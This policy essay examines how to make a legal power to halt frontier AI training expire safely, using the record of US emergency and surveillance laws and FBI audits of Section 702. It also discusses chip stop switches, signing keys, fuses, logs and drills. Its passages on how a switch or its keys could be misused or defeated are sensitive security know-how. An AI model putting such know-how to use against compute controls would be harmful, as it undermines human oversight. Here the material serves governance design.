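The simplest sunset clause sets a fixed end date for a power. To keep the power past that date, its supporters must win votes in both chambers, and usually the president's signature, whereas a permanent power lasts until its opponents do the same to repeal it.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to extend the longer they last. The president could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. A second two-month extension would need 60 per cent, a third 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 per cent for every extension after the first.

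A halt could also expire unless someone keeps certifying that the danger persists. Unlike a fixed end date, this ties the power to its purpose, but it offers no protection if the person who certifies the danger also holds the power.

### What happened to American powers with an end date

The one-year expiry rule in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 is weak because the president can extend an emergency by giving notice that it continues. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

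Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, it has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

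Two surveillance laws put the burden on supporters instead. The Patriot Act of 2001 widened the government's powers to wiretap and demand business records. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person.

| Date | What Congress did | House | Senate |
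|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Passed the Patriot Act, with 16 provisions to end in 2005 | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| March 2006 | Made 14 of them permanent and renewed two | 251–174 | 89–10 |
| May 2011 | Renewed those two and a related power for four years | 250–153 | 72–23 |
| June 2015 | Let all three lapse briefly, then renewed them with new limits | 338–88 | 67–32 |
| March 2020 | Let all three lapse after the chambers failed to agree on one text | – | – |
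| July 2008 | Passed Section 702, to end in 2012 | 293–129 | 69–28 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | 301–118 | 73–23 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for six years | 256–164 | 65–34 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with many changes | 273–147 | 60–34 |
| June 2026 | Let it lapse after a short extension failed in the House | 198–218 | – |

Under Ackerman's thresholds, both laws would have ended much sooner. The Patriot Act provisions would have needed 60 per cent in 2006 but got 59 in the House. Section 702 would have been renewed in 2012 but not in 2018, when it would have needed 70 per cent and got 61. Members might have voted differently under these thresholds, and Ackerman meant them for emergencies lasting months, so the comparison only shows how demanding they are.

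That strictness could be dangerous for a halt, because after about six months little more than a fifth of the legislators could end a justified one, and a few rich companies might persuade that many. A rising majority suits an emergency halt that an official orders before lawmakers have debated it, but a halt meant to last for years needs an ordinary law with its own end date. The rising-majority rule would also have to be in a constitution to be secure, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by simple majority.

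### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to end on 20 April 2026. Trump wanted another 18 months without changes. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that in the early hours of 17 April, a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year renewal and 20 blocked the 18-month one. Congress then extended the law to 30 April by voice vote (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed*, 2026).

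On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. To win over Republican rebels, House leaders had attached a ban on a digital dollar, even though the Senate's majority leader had already ruled out the ban, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, which Democrats had refused to support while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. The law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

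The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). If quarrels over a currency and an appointment can help end a power that officials value this much, similar quarrels could also end a justified halt.

End dates have a mixed record of preventing renewal by default. A power lasts when its holder can renew it alone, as with the Iran emergency. Congress usually renewed powers even when it had to vote on them, and it made most of the Patriot Act provisions permanent at the first opportunity. But the end dates gave critics a regular chance to win changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally amended Section 702 when renewing it. In 2024, a House proposal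 to require a warrant for searching the collected messages for Americans' communications failed on a 212 to 212 tie.

Leaders can avoid that debate by attaching a renewal to a bill that Congress feels it must pass. They did this in December 2023, when the annual defence bill extended Section 702 by four months. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a push to do it again before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the law takes over. However, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that some key lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, which would also delay the Chip Security Act.

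A halt law should schedule its own renewal vote. A standalone renewal bill could come to the floor automatically a year before the law expires, with time for amendments. Congress can waive its own rules, but its leaders would have to do so openly.

### Why the switch outlasts the law

Section 702's lapse has changed little so far. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Companies must therefore keep handing over messages until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially.

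Officials who still have the equipment have a reason to look for another legal basis for using it. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

The problem would be worse for an off switch. When the law lapses, officials lose the right to stop a chip, but the switch will still work for anyone who holds the signing key, and a chip sold shortly before the law ends may run for years afterwards. The law should state that once it lapses, existing stop orders can run for no more than their remaining days and can't be renewed, and that officials can't use another statute to operate the switch. It also needs a technical plan for removing the switch.

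**Expiring keys.** A chip could ignore stop commands after a certain date, but it would then need a clock that its owner can't change, so it is simpler to have the chip count its operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would do about 1.6 × 10^23 in five years of constant use, and could ignore stop commands once it reached that number. This expiry would be hard to reverse, because no owner would willingly install an update that keeps a chip stoppable. If the legislature renewed the power, the renewal would mostly apply to new chips.

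Under operating licences, an expired key has the opposite effect, because a chip that can't renew its licence stops. To end the power without shutting down the chips, the key holders would have to sign a release message telling each chip to run without licences permanently. Thieves and hostile governments would want that message more than any other, so it should need more signatures than a stop, and the holders should issue it for one batch of chips at a time.

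A firmware update can delete the switch, but a later update can restore it. For the guarantee processor, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes microscopic fuses that permanently disable a chip if somebody opens its enclosure. Engineers could use the same kind of fuse to disconnect the switch from the rest of the chip, so that no later government could reconnect it. But anyone who can blow that fuse can also defeat a lawful halt, so a removable switch is easier to attack than a permanent one.

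The same proposal would let later firmware shorten or lengthen the interval between compulsory updates. A government could shorten it to tighten its control without a new law. The hardware should set a minimum interval that no update can shorten.

**Destroying keys in public.** A halt key could be handled as openly as the master key for the internet's address system. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, uses that key at filmed ceremonies, with trusted volunteers from several countries present. It deleted the first key the same way after replacing it. If using the halt key takes three of five shares, the key is useless once three holders have destroyed their shares and every copy of them. If the chips need licences to run, the holders have to release the chips before they destroy the key. A ceremony can show that the holders destroyed the devices on the table, but not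 that nobody kept a copy, whereas a blown fuse works even if somebody did.

### Will rivals simply wait?

Critics can object that an expiring halt invites rivals to keep their chips and staff ready and start on the day it ends. This is a serious problem if the stop and the system for ordering stops end together. Lawmakers can give them different end dates:

| What expires | Length | Who renews it | If nobody does |
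|---|---|---|---|
| A stop on one system | 72 hours, then 14 days, then up to 60 days at a time | Judges, after a hearing | The system may resume |
| An emergency halt on all frontier training | Two months at a time | The legislature, by a rising majority | Training may resume under the usual rules |
| The legal power to order stops | Five years | The legislature, in a separate vote a year ahead | No new stops, and existing ones run out |
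| The switch and its keys | Two years after the legal power ends | Nobody, unless the legislature restores the power | Key holders release the chips and destroy the keys |

A developer who waits out a 60-day stop with 20,000 idle chips loses about $58 million at $2 per chip-hour, and judges might renew the stop. If the developer resumes the same dangerous work, officials can order another stop based on new evidence. Planning a forbidden run for the day the legal power ends is also risky, because the legislature could restore the power within weeks (last row).

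The drawback is a two-year dormant period when a working switch exists but no law governs it. The key holders should keep their shares offline then, and any use of the switch should be a crime. A designer who fears a future government more than a future AI system could shorten the period to a few months. None of this restrains a country outside the halt, which doesn't need to wait.

### What audits of the FBI found

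Messages collected under Section 702 include conversations between foreigners and Americans. The FBI can search its share of these messages for an American's name without a warrant, but only if it has specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes how FBI staff broke this rule and how the government responded.

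Justice Department auditors noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2020 and 2021 they found improper searches on people arrested at protests, on members of Congress, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An April 2022 court opinion counted over 278,000 improper searches, according to the blogger Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*.

Many of the violations had simple causes. The software included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it by accident. A batch tool let one bad decision produce thousands of searches. Staff could also pick their justification from a ready-made list, and the surveillance court doubted that this was enough.

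From 2021 the FBI excluded the data from searches by default, made staff write out their reasons, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, except when life is at risk. It also kept political appointees out of approvals for sensitive searches.

After the first reforms, the FBI's own auditors found that 96 per cent of searches followed the rules, which HSToday describes as a "14% improvement". The earlier rate was therefore 82 or about 84 per cent, depending on whether HSToday means percentage points or a relative increase. The inspector general put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

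Searches for Americans also fell, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If 98.6 per cent of the 2025 searches complied with the rules, about 100 were improper.

### What the audits missed

These rates cover only what the FBI counted as a search. Staff could also filter earlier results to show only one person's messages, including an American's. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an account by a critic of the programme, explains that agencies did not log this filtering as a search. The approval rules, the audits and the annual count therefore did not cover it.

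In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to the filters and ordered changes. Eight days later a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, claimed 98.9 per cent compliance without mentioning the ruling. It gives this as the rate for searches that the FBI itself had identified as concerning Americans, so it could be accurate and still leave out the problem. The government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) gives a milder account, in which the Justice Department concluded that using the filter should count as a search and the FBI now records it.

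The auditors had other limits too. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its senior post in a reorganisation. Some violations come to light only if staff report themselves. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found that the FBI relied on self-reporting for a different investigative power, although the FBI thought this probably undercounted violations. The inspector general had only one year after the 2024 reforms to study and would not conclude that the problems were over.

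A falling count also does not prove that staff behave better. Several officials told the inspector general they worried that agents had stopped running searches they should run. In a halt system, the same caution would lead staff not to order stops they should order.

### Checking a halt system

The filter dispute suggests that the log should record every time anyone displays, filters or exports a company's monitoring data, or feeds it into another program, whatever the software calls the action. Each entry should contain a hash of the entry before it, and the operator should publish the latest hash every day. If someone later changes an entry, every hash after it changes too, so the log no longer matches the published hashes.

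A log doesn't reveal actions that nobody recorded in it. The devices that hold the keys should therefore sign a stop or a licence only after the log returns a receipt, and should keep their own count of signatures. An auditor can then compare that count with the number of signatures in the log.

Officials should publish counts of look-ups, orders, renewals and refusals every quarter. They should also count warnings that they rejected or answered late, because a count of orders alone doesn't show whether officials were restrained or failed to act. Each company should receive a list of all look-ups of its own data after six months, unless a judge approves a delay. Companies would check these lists more eagerly than an auditor would, since they know which of their data a rival would want to see.

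An inspector general needs technical staff, access to the raw systems and protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. For a halt system, the legislature could appoint the inspector for a single seven-year term and allow only a court to dismiss them. The inspector should also be able to compel testimony. During the FBI review, the deputy director, who must approve the most sensitive searches, declined an interview. The inspector general didn't try to compel him, mainly because the deputy director had started only weeks before the review period ended.

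Staff may know about misuse that doesn't appear in any log, such as an official phoning a friend at the monitoring agency to ask for a rival's figures. Engineers, key holders and company employees should be able to take evidence, even classified evidence, to the inspector or a legislative committee. The law should presume that any dismissal or loss of security clearance within two years of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise.

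Drills can show whether people would act in time and whether they would refuse an improper order. Some drills should present evidence that justifies a stop, and in others an apparently senior official should demand a stop without evidence. Perez wants the law to require companies to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where it can be halted, and only practice shows whether they have maintained it.

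Twenty drills with five key holders would produce 100 decisions. If a stop was justified in every drill and holders refused 20 times, the true rate of wrongful refusal would probably lie between 13 and 29 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but better than the assumed odds designers must use today. Drills need separate keys and test chips so that a mistake does not trigger a real stop. In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent a live missile warning to the whole state during a drill, and the authorities took 38 minutes to correct it.

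Penalties should depend on intent. The FBI suspends access after an improper search, increases the consequences for repeated negligence, and refers possible deliberate misuse to its inspection division. The failed House bill of April would have added up to five years in prison for intentional misuse. A halt law could reserve prison for forging evidence, leaking secrets or avoiding the log. It should not punish officials who record honest reasons for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because fear of punishment will make officials wait too long in a real emergency.

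### Warning signs of misuse

| Warning sign | Where it would appear | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups concentrate on one company | Access log | It runs the largest clusters |
| Look-ups rise just before a rival's launch or bid | Access log, compared with market news | A routine inspection was due |
| Key devices record more signatures than the log | Device counters and the log | A failed test |
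| Licences lapse mostly at one company | Licence records | A broken connection |
| Officials use the emergency procedure routinely | Register of orders | A series of real attacks |
| Renewals repeat old evidence | Court files | The danger hasn't changed |
| Searches fall after a new software tool arrives | Published counts and software change records | Staff need fewer searches |
| Auditors' posts stay empty | Staffing and budget reports | A shortage of specialists |
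| Officials publish rulings or counts late | Publication calendar | A slow secrecy review |
| Drills stop or holders approve everything | Drill reports | The scenarios were too easy |

Several of these signs appear only when somebody compares two records. The inspector should therefore receive all the records directly, compare them every month and open an inquiry within 14 days of finding a mismatch. If the key devices show signatures that are missing from the log, the holders should replace their shares at once, because a thief, if there is one, could use the switch during the inquiry.
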